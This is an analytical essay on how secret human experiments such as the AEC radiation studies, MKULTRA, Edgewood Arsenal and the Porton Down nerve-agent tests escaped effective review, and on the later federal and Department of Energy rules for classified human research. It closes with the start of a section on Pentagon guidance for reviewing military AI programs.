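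The experiments ended after junior faculty at the university investigated them and published a critical report, according to *Wilson Memorandum*. They could do this because they knew about the project and were free to discuss it. This took about a decade, which was very late for the patients, but it took nearly half a century for the plutonium injections.

### What secrecy explains

For most of the period, little human radiation research was classified. ACHRE found that after about 1950 the government very rarely classified the existence of such research. In 1955 the chairman of the AEC's biology and medicine committee wrote that less than 5 percent of its medical program was classified. If secrecy were the main cause of failure, the worst abuses should have been concentrated in this small classified share.

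That figure overstates how open the program was. Two months earlier, George LeRoy, a medical school dean who advised the AEC on bomb tests, had told a Senate subcommittee that a considerable amount of information had not reached doctors and scientists. The AEC sometimes denied experimenting on humans at all, even while its isotope office advertised the results. Officials also used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn infants for research on radioactive fallout. No outsider could properly review that collection, whether or not the files were classified, because its stated purpose was false.

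But much of the failure to protect people came from ordinary medical practice. In the 1940s and 1950s, physicians commonly used patients as research subjects without their knowledge or consent. The American Medical Association adopted principles for human experiments in 1946, and Moreno's *Reassessing the Influence of the Nuremberg Code on American Medical Ethics* discusses them along with the Code. Few institutions, however, had a committee to enforce such rules for patients. Even if the AEC had declassified every experiment in 1950, many doctors would probably have seen little wrong with some of them.

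The three main cases differ in both secrecy and advance review. The plutonium injections were secret and had no independent advance review. The isotope program was public and had independent advance review, enforced through control of the isotope supply. The Cincinnati study was public, but it began without a government requirement for advance review of the risks. The contrast between the isotope program and Cincinnati suggests that having a reviewer who can stop a project matters a great deal, even when the work is public. None of the three was a secret program with an independent reviewer who could refuse permission. The Pentagon's 1953 procedure comes closest, but its reviewers were not independent. ACHRE later recommended that outside panels with security clearances review classified human research, which would have filled this gap.

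Secrecy had a clearer effect on what happened after a failure. It let the AEC use a consent rule as a reason to conceal experiments done without consent, and in a few cases it kept subjects and their families from seeking redress. Patients in the Cincinnati project were also badly protected, but outsiders could find the project, criticize it and help end it.

### What the archives cannot show

ACHRE's list covers experiments the government sponsored, so it would normally leave out proposals that reviewers stopped. A service secretary might have refused an experiment under the 1953 policy, or a local isotope committee might have persuaded a doctor not to apply. Such successes would leave few traces, especially in secret programs, where fewer people knew what had been proposed.

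Some potentially important collections of records had evidently disappeared or been destroyed years before the committee looked for them. The Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's records, had 3.2 million cubic feet of them in dozens of places, many poorly catalogued. It did not expect to find every relevant document. *Human Experimentation* (1994), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, identified hundreds of radiological, chemical and biological experiments with hundreds of thousands of subjects, but warned that the exact numbers might never be known.

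An early count of secret radiation releases into the environment missed most of them. In late 1993 government auditors knew of thirteen. By the time ACHRE finished, the agencies had found several hundred. Where researchers had reconstructed the doses, the releases were unlikely to have directly harmed the public on their own, so secrecy did not always come with serious injury. There is little evidence about whether this was due to careful review, low doses or luck.

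ACHRE found evidence that officials had considered keeping secret records to evaluate possible claims from service members exposed to radiation, but neither ACHRE nor the government could say whether those records had existed.

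## What official inquiries found about secret drug and nerve agent tests

During the same decades, American and British officials secretly tested drugs and nerve agents on people. These programs had reviewers of a sort, including CIA inspectors, the secretary of the Army and an English coroner. Later inquiries described what those reviewers knew and did, so we can ask why they did not protect people better.

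### How the CIA approved MKULTRA

MKULTRA was the CIA's main research program on chemical and biological ways to control human behavior. Allen Dulles, the agency's director, approved it in April 1953 at the suggestion of Richard Helms, a senior official in the clandestine service. CIA officers feared that the Soviet Union was using drugs in interrogations and had tried to buy the world's supply of LSD, a hallucinogen. But a Senate committee under Frank Church found that defense soon became secondary. *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), the US Senate's record of a later public hearing, includes the committee's findings.

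Helms thought about 6 percent of the CIA technical staff's research was too sensitive for ordinary contracts, partly because scientists feared that signing one would hurt their reputations. Dulles let the staff pay for this work without contracts or regular audits. Two research officials had to approve each project before the staff could spend money on it, but neither was responsible for representing the people who would take the drugs. MKULTRA's share of the research budget eventually reached 20 percent, and inspectors later found that many of its projects were not sensitive enough to justify the exemption.

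The CIA counted 149 subprojects in 1977. Six involved tests on people who did not know they were being tested, 14 definitely used volunteers and 19 probably did. Some volunteers had little freedom to refuse. At a federal prison for drug addicts in Lexington, Kentucky, inmates who agreed to take hallucinogens were rewarded with the drug they were addicted to. The CIA sent much of its money through foundations, so most of the universities and hospitals did not know where it came from. Even a careful committee at one of these universities could not have asked how the CIA meant to use the results.

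### Frank Olson's death

On November 19, 1953, scientists from the CIA and the Army's biological warfare center met at a cabin in Maryland. Two CIA officers, Sidney Gottlieb and Robert Lashbrook, served them Cointreau containing LSD and told them so roughly twenty minutes after they finished their drinks. One of the guests, a civilian Army scientist named Frank Olson, became depressed and paranoid. Lashbrook took him to New York to see Harold Abramson, an allergist with no degree in psychiatry. Abramson was the nearest doctor who had both a CIA clearance and experience with LSD. Early on November 28, Olson fell to his death from the tenth-floor hotel room he was sharing with Lashbrook.

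CIA officials had already given instructions that should have prevented the experiment. Helms had called LSD "dynamite" and told the head of the technical staff to inform him whenever anyone planned to use it. Frank Wisner, who ran the clandestine service, had required his own approval for any use of the drug. Gottlieb asked only his immediate supervisor, and later testified that he did not remember either instruction.

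Within weeks of Olson's death, the CIA's general counsel wrote to the inspector general, the agency's internal investigator, that the failure to take reasonable precautions was "culpable negligence". Dulles wrote critical letters to Gottlieb and to the official who had approved the experiment, telling Gottlieb that he had not properly considered the rights of the person taking the drug. But the two men had to hand the letters back after reading them, and the deputy director instructed Helms to tell them that "these are not reprimands". The CIA helped Olson's family obtain death benefits without telling them about the LSD.

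On February 12, 1954, the day Dulles signed the letters, the inspector general reviewed a report on another MKULTRA project. In it, the same officers said they wanted to drug people without their knowledge and observe them under questioning. The Church Committee found no evidence that anyone stopped this project before 1963.

In 1957 the inspector general surveyed the whole technical division. His team apparently did not hear about the tests on unwitting people, even though his office had reviewed that report three years earlier. The team did learn about the division's other work, and he called some of it "unethical and illicit". He recommended hiding that work from the American public because exposure would damage the agency's missions. He also opposed giving the CIA's chief doctor a say over drug operations, calling the idea "completely unrealistic".

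### The 1963 inspection

In the spring of 1963, an inspector named John Vance found the tests by accident near the end of another survey of the division. John Earman, the inspector general, had his staff prepare only one copy of the resulting report, the CIA's *Report of Inspection of MKULTRA* (1963), and sent it to the director. Senate investigators read it twelve years later. The version that the CIA approved for release in 2019 still has deletions.

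Earman reported that agents of the federal Bureau of Narcotics had been giving MKULTRA drugs to unwitting people since 1955, first on the West Coast and then, starting in 1961, on the East Coast as well. Some were informers or suspected criminals, but the agents also chose people from every social level. The CIA paid for a safehouse on each coast where the agents could watch the effects. Several people became ill for hours or days, and at least one went to the hospital. The agents were not qualified scientific observers, and they could follow up only by asking guarded questions. One of the main factors in deciding whether to run a test was the risk that an outside doctor would correctly diagnose the illness.

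Only two people in the division knew the whole program, and they had written little of it down. The division kept no records of how it planned or approved these tests. The inspectors would normally have traced each drug from the choice of a researcher through the costs and results, but they could not do this from the MKULTRA files.

Earman recommended ending the tests on unwitting people in the United States. He wanted the division to test its materials only in accredited research institutions, write a plan and an annual review for every project, and open its technical records to auditors. He acknowledged that the tests jeopardized citizens' rights, but the reason he gave for ending them was that their possible benefits did not justify the risk of exposure and damage to the CIA. He did not recommend ending tests on foreigners, and he suggested that some undercover officers overseas were better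 placed than narcotics agents to carry out realistic tests.

The CIA suspended the tests on unwitting Americans that year after Earman's report, but nobody formally canceled them. In May, Helms, who now ran the clandestine service, had briefed John McCone, the new director, and told Earman that McCone "indicated no disagreement", so the tests would go on. In December 1963 and again in 1964, Helms pressed to resume the tests, arguing that the CIA was falling behind the Soviet Union. In his last memo he conceded that "we have no answer to the moral issue" and asked for either a resumption or a definite cancellation, but he got neither. The rest of MKULTRA continued under tighter controls, with a shrinking budget, until the late 1960s. The CIA could not be certain that the narcotics agents had stopped too, because it had only an informal arrangement with their bureau.

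An inspector within the agency found its most dangerous domestic drug tests and got them stopped twelve years before the public heard about them. This is probably the best evidence in these cases that closed review can work. But the tests had already gone on for about a decade, and the inspector found them only by luck.

### The destroyed files

In January 1973, Helms, by then the CIA's director, and Gottlieb were about to retire. On Helms's verbal orders, Gottlieb had his staff destroy the MKULTRA files. Helms testified in 1975 that they wanted to spare outsiders who had helped the program any "follow-up or questions, embarrassment, if you will". Under the agency's rule on retiring records, officials were supposed to make sure that people unfamiliar with the events could later reconstruct the complete story. At least one of Gottlieb's assistants protested that the research would be hard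 to reconstruct without the files. The destruction also prevented the CIA from finding people it had drugged and offering them medical help.

Olson's case became public in 1975, after a presidential commission under Nelson Rockefeller disclosed the suicide of an unnamed Army employee who had received LSD. The Church Committee and a Senate health subcommittee under Edward Kennedy then investigated. They had the 1963 report and testimony from former officials, many of whom said they remembered little. The Church Committee found no evidence that anyone had told Congress about the testing programs while they were running.

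Two years later a CIA employee answering freedom-of-information requests found seven more boxes in a storage center. The division's budget section had filed them separately, so Gottlieb's staff had missed them in 1973 and CIA searchers had missed them in 1975. The boxes held mostly financial records, such as vouchers and approvals for advances. The files named 185 outside researchers and 80 institutions, but none of the people who were unwittingly given drugs in the tests. They also showed that some of those people were sex offenders in a state hospital.

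Stansfield Turner, then the CIA's director, discussed the boxes at the public hearing in August 1977 but gave senators the researchers' names only on a classified basis. HistoryNet's *Gottlieb Testifies On CIA Drug Program* reports that Gottlieb testified in closed session in September, with immunity from prosecution. Kennedy complained that one person using the Freedom of Information Act had accomplished what two Senate committees could not. Although the committees could question officials, the request made someone at the CIA keep looking.

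### Edgewood Arsenal

The Army ran a larger program at Edgewood Arsenal, its chemical warfare research center in Maryland, where it carried out classified medical studies from 1955 to 1975 with nerve agents, antidotes, hallucinogens, irritants and blistering agents. According to the Military Health System's *Edgewood Arsenal Chemical Agent Exposure Studies* (2015), the studies were meant to ensure that the military could protect its members. Texas Standard reports that more than 7,000 soldiers took part. The Army swore them to secrecy, told them to expect no long-term effects, and planned no follow-up care.

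The Pentagon's secret 1953 consent policy covered these soldiers, and the Army's own guidelines required its secretary to approve such projects. In July 1975, after the Olson disclosure, the acting secretary suspended all human testing and ordered the Army's inspector general to investigate. Two members of the inspector general's staff, James Taylor and William Johnson, reported in 1976 that officials had repeatedly avoided the approval procedure.

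According to the National Academies summary of their report, the Army submitted seven projects for approval in August 1953 but left out Operation TOP HAT, in which soldiers in Alabama tested ways to decontaminate people after exposure to mustard gas, nerve agents and biological weapons. The soldiers had not volunteered and did not know what the Army was testing. Officials argued that the exercise was part of the soldiers' ordinary duties. For other projects, researchers often asked to test a whole class of drugs instead of one drug at a stated dose. Reviewers approved one study of nerve gas in the lungs after a cursory look, although the proposal did not name the gases. In 1957 researchers moved to more potent nerve agents without seeking new approval, arguing that they were extending old projects. Two years later the secretary of the Army, Wilber Brucker, gave blanket approval for work with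 "non-lethal incapacitating agents".

The Army's LSD tests followed the same pattern. Officials sent the plan to the secretary in April 1956, and the Army's chief of staff authorized it less than a month later. The Church Committee found no written approval from the secretary and no evidence that he had reviewed the plan. When Army intelligence wanted a new series of tests in 1958, Edgewood's medical laboratories did not submit it to the surgeon general, because they thought the 1956 authorization covered it.

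Consent had become almost as much of a formality. The General Accounting Office's *Review of the U.S. Army's Use of Volunteers in Research Experiments* (1984) reports that the inspectors found many volunteers had signed an all-purpose agreement that did not describe the experiment or the chemical. The form for the LSD tests did not mention LSD and warned only of "transitory discomfort". Volunteers in the intelligence tests also signed a statement that threatened them with military punishment if they revealed Army intelligence's involvement. The Church Committee pointed out that a soldier with aftereffects might therefore have been unable to seek medical help immediately. His doctor could not have learned about the test from his medical records either, because the Army did not start adding the Edgewood experiments to them until the 1980s.

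Army intelligence also used LSD in real interrogations, on ten people in Europe in 1961 and seven in Asia in 1962. None had volunteered or knew about the drug. The staff who proposed these tests in 1959 wrote that there had not been "a single case of residual ill effect" from LSD. Olson had worked for the Army, and his immediate superior knew about the experiment in Maryland. The intelligence staff apparently did not, because few people were allowed to know about each program, so they planned the tests without the government's most important safety finding.

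The Army stopped these interrogations without outside pressure. After a briefing on the results in April 1963, Major General C. F. Leonard ordered an end to the field tests. Army intelligence then asked for a rule against using drugs in interrogations without the department's permission. It argued that the drugs produced unreliable information and raised moral, legal, medical and political problems.

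Taylor and Johnson blamed secrecy for much of what had gone wrong. They concluded that because the Army kept even its guidelines secret, people could misread them, not know about them, or disregard them. But secrecy doesn't excuse Brucker, who knew enough about the requirement for his approval to give it in advance.

The Army had started to change its procedures before the scandal. The US Army's *Use of Volunteers as Subjects of Research* (1974), a revised regulation, gave the surgeon general final approval over most research with volunteers, but not over research with chemical and nuclear agents, which still needed the secretary's approval. By 1984 the Army's medical research command had two levels of review committee. The higher committee had twelve members, including at least one from outside the Army, and advised the surgeon general. The General Accounting Office checked records of 50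 experiments and found minutes showing that the reviews were taking place. It also read the written explanations for volunteers in 104 experiments and found that they met the consent requirements, but it did not check whether all the volunteers had received them.

### Ronald Maddison and Porton Down

On May 6, 1953, scientists at Porton Down, the British chemical warfare research center, poured 200 milligrams of the nerve agent sarin onto cloth tied to the arm of Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old airman. He lost consciousness within half an hour and died that day, according to the University of Kent's *Cold War at Porton Down*. An identical test two days earlier had caused an adverse blood result in another serviceman. The defense ministry acknowledged this in a parliamentary statement (Hansard, 2004) and apologized for going ahead with Maddison's test.

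In England, a coroner independent of the government investigates sudden deaths. The coroner in Maddison's case held the inquest in secret for reasons of national security, so the public could not hear or challenge the evidence. The coroner's verdict was misadventure, a finding that nobody had killed Maddison unlawfully.

A scientific committee under the physiologist Edgar Adrian then examined the testing program, and Porton Down later resumed nerve agent tests at lower doses. The change reduced the physical danger but may have done little for consent. The law firm Leigh Day's *Porton Down tests declared unethical* says that its clients, veterans of tests from the 1940s to the 1980s, were not told which chemicals they would receive or the risks. The firm was suing the ministry for compensation, so it had an interest in this account. The ministry's research ethics committee now reviews its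 studies on human subjects.

Wiltshire police opened an inquiry into the tests in 1999, and in 2002 the High Court quashed the first verdict and ordered a new inquest, which was held in public. After 64 days of evidence, the jury decided in November 2004 that Maddison had been unlawfully killed, as BBC News' *Nerve gas death was 'unlawful'* (2004) reported. The ministry first said it would challenge the verdict, then accepted in 2006 that it had been grossly negligent. The settlement left the question of consent open, according to The Independent's *MoD reaches deal on nerve gas death*. Maddison's family said he thought he was helping to find a cure for the common cold, while the government maintained that he had given informed consent. Prosecutors decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone, according to LCCSA's *In the Media*.

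The closed inquest cleared the authorities, but the open one fifty years later did not. Openness may explain part of the difference, but the second inquest also had the results of a long police inquiry, and attitudes toward human experiments had changed a great deal by then. The first inquest shows more clearly that an independent official with legal powers can still produce a verdict that outsiders cannot check.

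### Why the courts gave little remedy

Two US Supreme Court decisions limited what victims and critics could get from the courts. *CIA v. Sims* (1985) began when a lawyer and a doctor from the consumer group Public Citizen requested the names of MKULTRA's researchers and institutions. The CIA released the names of institutions that consented and withheld the rest. The Court ruled that the CIA's director could withhold the researchers' names because they were "intelligence sources", even if they had not been promised confidentiality. The director could also withhold an institution's name if it might help someone identify a researcher. The CIA, which had run the program, therefore kept control over much of the information that outsiders needed to investigate it.

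*United States v. Stanley* (1987) concerned James Stanley, a sergeant who volunteered in 1958 for what he believed was a test of protective clothing. The Army secretly gave him LSD, and he found out only in 1975, when it wrote to invite him to a follow-up study. Earlier decisions already prevented service members from suing the government for injuries "incident to service". The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Stanley could not seek damages from individual officials for violating his constitutional rights either, because such lawsuits would interfere with military discipline. The ruling did not depend on secrecy, so it would have applied even if the Army had published details of the tests.

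Together, these decisions meant that soldiers could not rely on a court to punish officials after a bad experiment, which made it more important for someone to stop such experiments beforehand.

### Absent, uninformed, overruled or unwilling

No reviewer in these cases met all five conditions for effective review:

| Reviewer | Notice | Access | Independence | Authority | Later account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
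| CIA inspector general, 1963 | By accident, after about ten years | Poor, because few records existed | Partial: he worked for the CIA's director | Could only recommend | Senate investigators read his report in 1975 |
| Secretary of the Army, for Edgewood | For some projects | Often only a general description | None: he ran the service doing the research | Could refuse permission | Army inspectors reported in 1976 |
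| Coroner in the first Maddison inquest | After the death | Unclear | Strong | Could reach a verdict, but too late for Maddison | Public inquest in 2004 |

Sometimes nobody consulted the obvious reviewer. The CIA's general counsel had called the Olson experiment negligent, but he did not learn about later tests on unwitting people until the 1970s. Giving him a veto would not have helped unless officials also had to tell him about every project.

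Others were uninformed, often because someone wanted them to be. In 1963 Helms doubted that even the CIA's deputy director needed a briefing. McCone's assistant testified that officials commonly treated a director's silence as approval, particularly for sensitive projects, because they wanted to write down as little as possible. A reviewer in this position needs a complete list of projects and a rule requiring written approval. Earman asked for better records for this reason, and the events of 1973 showed that someone also has to stop officials from destroying them.

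The clearest case of a reviewer being overruled involved the CIA's doctors. In 1957 they considered LSD medically dangerous and wanted a doctor to examine people beforehand and be present when they received it. The technical division replied that its own trained staff could give the drug safely without either precaution. The clandestine service kept the final decision, so the doctors would have needed the power to refuse, which the AEC's isotope subcommittee had.

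The most serious failures came from people who knew enough and did not act. Dulles knew how Olson had died, and the 1957 inspector general knew that some of the division's work was illicit. Brucker gave up his power to refuse each new drug. Harry Giordano, who led the Bureau of Narcotics in the program's later years, told Gottlieb that he "didn't want to know the details", according to a 1967 memo by Gottlieb. More access would not have changed much for these men. They needed to expect that someone outside would eventually judge their actions, or someone with other duties needed to make the decision.

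Even the officials who stopped tests had mixed reasons. Earman mainly wanted to protect the CIA from exposure, and Army intelligence doubted that its drugged prisoners were telling the truth. Their strongest arguments for stopping would have disappeared if the CIA had found a safer cover story or LSD had worked better in interrogations, but the people taking the drug would have been in just as much danger.

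## The 1997 rules for classified human research and what became of them

ACHRE accepted that some secret research on human subjects served national security, and it did not ask the government to end such research, but it thought these projects should be a "rare event". It worried that the rules allowed exceptions to informed consent even in secret projects and required no special review for such projects. The committee proposed five requirements to fill these gaps. President Clinton responded on March 27, 1997, with a memorandum to nineteen senior officials, *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (Federal Register, 1997).

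### The panel that ACHRE wanted

Clinton accepted most of ACHRE's list. ACHRE wanted every subject to give informed consent, and Clinton's memorandum directed agencies to forbid waivers of consent in classified research. ACHRE wanted subjects to know that a project was classified, and Clinton added that researchers must explain what "classified" means. ACHRE also wanted subjects to know which agency was sponsoring the work, but Clinton let an agency head withhold the name if disclosing it might compromise intelligence sources or methods and the research involved no more than minimal risk. The last item was permanent records. According to its introduction, the memorandum requires them, but none of its numbered provisions does.

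ACHRE and Clinton differed mainly on who should review the research. ACHRE had proposed an "independent panel of nongovernmental experts and citizen representatives", all with clearances, which would judge the science, weigh the risks and benefits, and make sure that subjects knew enough to consent. Clinton kept the ordinary IRB, required it to include a cleared member from outside the government, and gave every member the right to appeal an approval.

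The administration's official reply to ACHRE, the Human Radiation Interagency Working Group's *Building Public Trust*, presents this as agreement with the call for special review and gives no reason for rejecting the panel. It rejects a similar panel that ACHRE wanted for secret releases into the environment on the grounds that such releases were extremely rare and a new body would add bureaucracy without necessarily protecting the public better. Officials may have rejected the human research panel for similar reasons.

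A panel of outsiders is more likely than a board with one outsider to include someone who objects to a flawed project, but the rest of the panel can outvote that person. Suppose three in ten qualified outsiders would object to a certain flawed project. A board with one outsider would have a 30 percent chance of including an outside objector, and a panel of five outsiders would have an 83 percent chance. But if the panel decided by majority vote, it would reject the project only 16 percent of the time. ACHRE's five points did not include an appeal for an objector who lost the vote, while Clinton's rules let a single member take an objection to higher officials. A board with several outsiders, each with a right of appeal, would probably have been stronger than either design.

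### One project under Clinton's rules

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to test software that judges from people's voices and faces whether they are lying. It plans to put sixty paid volunteers from outside the government through mock interrogations, with instructions to some of them to lie. Assume that the agencies have turned all of Clinton's proposals into binding rules. The project could end at any of these points:

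| Step | Who can stop the project | Why they might |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | The agency's leaders or lawyers | The agency has no final rule on classified human research, so it may not do any |
| Board meeting | A majority of the IRB members present | The interrogations are too harsh, or volunteers could not give valid consent without secrets the agency will not share |
| Naming the sponsor | The agency itself | The risk is more than minimal, so it must tell volunteers its name, and it would rather withdraw |
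| Personal approval | The agency head | Any reason |
| First appeal | The agency head | A board member who opposed the project persuades the head to overrule the board |
| Second appeal | The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, or a new board if the director convenes one | The same member persuades the director or the new board |
| Consent | The volunteers | Too few agree after hearing that the project is classified |
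| After the start | The IRB | A volunteer suffers unexpected serious harm |

The memorandum rules out expedited review, in which the chair or a few experienced members approve low-risk research, so the whole board has to consider the project. Before declaring the sponsor's name too sensitive to disclose, the agency head has to consult the director of central intelligence and the national security adviser about sources and methods, and the director of the science office about the risk.

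The first appeal adds little, because it goes to a person who has to approve the project anyway. The second is more useful because it goes to the director of the science office, who has no stake in the lie detector, though the director works for the same president as the agency head. The director can also hand the decision to a board of cleared people from outside the government, which would be close to what ACHRE wanted. But ACHRE's panel would have examined every project, while this board meets only if a member of the project's review board opposes it, loses the first appeal and makes a second, and the director then decides to convene the outside board.

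Board members can appeal only approvals, and researchers have no similar way to challenge a rejection, so the appeals process favors caution. But no one in the table is responsible for considering what will happen to prisoners whom the software later labels as liars, because the prisoners, unlike the volunteers, are not research subjects.

### The joint rule

On March 28, Energy Secretary Federico Peña read out the president's *Statement on Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (Clinton, 1997), in which Clinton recalled promising that ACHRE's report would not be left on the shelf "to gather dust". But the memorandum's protections for consent, board membership and appeals were still proposals, which the agencies had to publish jointly, led by an office in the Department of Health and Human Services. The agencies had a year to consider comments and issue final rules.

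The agencies do not appear to have finished the joint rule. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Develop Notice 443.1*, written after a legal review in June 2015, describes the memorandum's requirements as additional to those in federal regulations. If the rule had been finished, the regulations would already have included those requirements. The agencies revised the Common Rule in 2017, but it still has no separate consent, membership or appeal provisions for classified research.

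The revision also made it easier to avoid review. Under the current Common Rule, authorized operational activities that support intelligence, defense and other national security missions do not count as research, and each agency decides which activities qualify. If the agency in the example tried its lie detector in real interrogations, it might be able to call this an operation and avoid IRB review.

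To discourage delay, Clinton ordered that from March 1998 no agency conduct or support classified human research unless it had issued the Common Rule with his changes. But his memorandum gave nobody a right to enforce it in court, and such research continued. In 2015, 18 years after Clinton signed the memorandum, lawyers at the Energy Department and its nuclear weapons agency concluded that it was still in effect, and the department then wrote internal requirements for its classified projects.

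It is also unclear whether the White House ever published the yearly counts. Each agency was supposed to report its current and recently completed projects, and the number of subjects in each, by September 30. The science office would then send the totals to the president and to the armed services and intelligence committees in Congress, and publish them in the Federal Register. The project numbers made public in 2018 and 2026 came from freedom-of-information requests to the Energy Department.

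Congress could have put stronger protections into law. In its 1997 reply, the working group acknowledged that some research lay outside federal protection and pointed to a Senate bill, S. 193, meant to protect all human subjects. The bill did not pass, and neither did a similarly named House bill in 2000. According to the Congressional Research Service, members introduced legislation to revise the Common Rule in every Congress from 1997 until at least 2005. Much of this effort concerned research in general, where far more people were at risk than in secret projects.

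### What the Energy Department requires now

The Energy Department inherited the AEC's laboratories, so it is a good place to see what became of the 1997 rules. Other federal agencies sponsor and pay for almost all of the department's classified human research, according to a department memo quoted in Aftergood (2016), *New Rules on Classified Human Subject Research at the Dept of Energy*. Aftergood speculates that some of the work might involve polygraphs or other ways to detect deception.

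The Department of Energy had already set up a central review board for classified research in 2012, according to ORISE's *Human Subjects Research*. After the lawyers' conclusion, the department issued *Protection of Human Subjects in Classified Research* (2016), a notice that closely followed Clinton's memorandum. The notice banned consent waivers and expedited review, required a cleared outsider on the board, and let members appeal up to the White House science office. The one important difference was that Clinton had required the agency head to approve each project personally, while the notice gave this decision to a lower official, who could choose whether to brief the secretary first.

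The Department of Energy later loosened some of these requirements. Its current order, *Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2026), approved in August, now lets boards waive consent for classified projects in categories that the Common Rule normally exempts, though the full board must still review them. Those categories include some research on existing data. For example, a board might waive consent for training a model on old travel records if the researchers couldn't identify the travelers.

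The last appeal also differs. A dissenting member who has failed to persuade the department's official and then the secretary may turn to either the director of the science office or the director of national intelligence. The wording seems to leave the choice to the member, which matters because the director of national intelligence oversees many of the agencies that might sponsor such work. Either director can convene a new board, but the requirement that its members be outsiders applies only "to the extent possible".

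The central board is not very independent of the department. The same official appoints the board's members, approves classified projects after the board does, and hears the first appeal. The managers of the department's two human-subjects programs co-chair the board, and the department's intelligence office supplies the vice chair and the administrator. In unclassified research, the outside member can't be a former employee of the institution, but for classified research the order excludes only current federal employees and current employees of the department's site contractors. A scientist who retired from a weapons laboratory last month could therefore serve as the outside member, as long as he or she still had a clearance.

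This probably makes it easier to find someone with both a clearance and the right knowledge. It also means the outsider may have spent a career among the people whose work the board reviews.

Other provisions improve on Clinton's. The board cannot conduct full-board business unless an outside member is present and voting, so officials cannot satisfy the rule just by appointing one. The department must keep the review records permanently and store copies of signed classified consent forms away from the researchers' office. Researchers must also tell subjects how to get a copy of their own form. James Stanley had no such protection, and learned that he had taken LSD from a letter the Army sent 17 years after the test.

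The order also covers "human terrain mapping", research on the social, cultural and political makeup of populations in unstable regions or where American forces operate. This work may become the basis for military action. Laboratories may only analyze and model de-identified data. Headquarters must approve each project in advance, and the department's intelligence office must also approve those done for intelligence agencies. These limits help prevent researchers from identifying people in the data, but they would not protect a village from a bad military decision based on a model of its loyalties that only looks accurate.

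### What the project lists show

The 2016 notice also required a yearly list of classified projects, and two of these lists have become public. *Classified Human Subjects Research Continues at DOE* (Aftergood, 2018) reported that the department had a dozen such projects in 2017, including Tristan, Idaho Bailiff and Moose Drool. Officials rated them all minimal risk, according to Unredacted's *But the Department of Defense…has performed more negligently* (2018).

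The Black Vault's *From Blue Dragon to Woodstock* (2026) puts the 2017 total at ten, perhaps because it counted finished projects differently. The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents, asked for the next list in March 2019. The department released the one-page list in January 2026.

That page, the Department of Energy's list for fiscal year 2018, contains 11 open projects and six that had ended. Five of the open projects were fully classified and the rest partly. All were again rated minimal risk. Six of the open projects had 417 to 617 subjects in total, including 200 to 400 in a project called Icarus. The other five had the entry "N/A-Big Data" instead of a number of subjects.

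Clinton asked for the number of subjects so that Congress and the public could see how many people secret research involved. In a data project, that number could be very large, and the people in the records may not know about the research. A minimal-risk rating covers only the risks they face as research subjects, so the list cannot show whether the resulting tools were safe to use on people.

Still, the lists support the argument for keeping rules public even when projects are secret. The Black Vault's request cited the 2016 notice by number and asked for the list it required. Because the department had published the notice, an outsider could ask for the list without knowing anything about Tristan or Icarus. Soldiers at Edgewood could not have used the Pentagon's 1953 policy this way because it was Top Secret.

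The next request may be harder. The Department of Energy's *Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2019) still required a summary of classified projects for the science office or the director of national intelligence, but the 2026 order does not. Staff must now enter all human research in a department database, without the 2019 order's exception for classified and intelligence projects, and update the entries every three years or after substantive changes. The database could be more useful than the old lists if the department lets the public see basic information about the classified entries, but the order doesn't require that.

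### Defense and intelligence agencies

The Energy lists do not cover research that other agencies run in their own facilities. In 1997 the administration promised that the Defense Department would publish a revised directive on human subjects that summer. Its next directive, *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards in DoD-Supported Research* (2002), came out nearly five years later and replaced one from 1983. A 2011 instruction with the same title covered classified research when Aftergood wrote about the Energy rules in 2016. According to Michigan State University's guidance for researchers, the Pentagon has since changed its instruction again, most recently in July 2025, and some parts of the department have their own policies and procedures.

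Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1981, separately requires intelligence agencies to follow Department of Health and Human Services guidelines when they sponsor or conduct research on human subjects, including the guidelines on documenting consent. The CIA also follows the Common Rule, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Current Federal Policies Governing Human Subject Research*. These rules are much stronger than any that applied to MKULTRA, but they apply only when officials recognize an activity as research on human subjects.

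### Evidence of compliance

The text of a rule is not enough to show what reviewers did. The declassified files of STAR GATE, a program that tested whether people could perceive distant places by psychic means, include a copy of a Department of Defense directive on human subjects. The directive made the heads of military departments and agencies responsible for protecting the subjects' rights and welfare. The copy suggests that people in the program could consult the rule, access that many AEC researchers lacked in 1947. It does not show that a board reviewed the experiments or changed any of them.

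The same problem affects the Energy Department's more detailed rules. They give a cleared outsider a vote and a right of appeal, but to know whether this protects anyone, we would need to know how often boards rejected or changed projects, how many members appealed, and how the appeals ended. Even then, ten years without an appeal could mean that the boards were careful enough to satisfy every member, or that members thought appealing was useless. The minutes and successive drafts of a few projects would help show which was true.

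The department should already have some of this information. The 2016 notice required it to check every two years whether boards that reviewed classified research were following the rules. The 2026 order requires "collaborative" consultations with its sites at least every three years, which are meant to produce recommendations. The order also requires prompt reports of serious or continuing violations, and of any project whose approval a board has suspended. The department could publish yearly totals of suspensions, rejections, appeals and consent waivers without describing a single project. With only about a dozen projects a year, readers might be able to guess from some of these totals which project had problems, but the department could prevent that by combining several years.

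## How AI in defense and intelligence programs is reviewed

Most military AI projects would never come before a human-subjects board, because they don't involve research on the people they affect. Their review depends instead on the Defense Department's guidance on responsible AI, its directive on autonomous weapons, and a presidential memo on AI in national security. Since 2024, officials have replaced, reinterpreted or ordered changes to each of these.

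### Guidance, a directive and a memo

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense set out six "Responsible AI" tenets for applying them, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. The tenets cover governance, users' trust in AI systems, how the department designs and buys those systems, the written requirements for them, cooperation with industry and allies, and staff training. A 2022 plan divided this work into 64 lines of effort. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the guidance, and the military services and defense agencies carry it out.

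The tenets are not binding, so a program manager presumably doesn't need a waiver to ignore one. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, called them "a memo" and "not a department instruction" in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), but added that the department had signaled that its staff should follow them.

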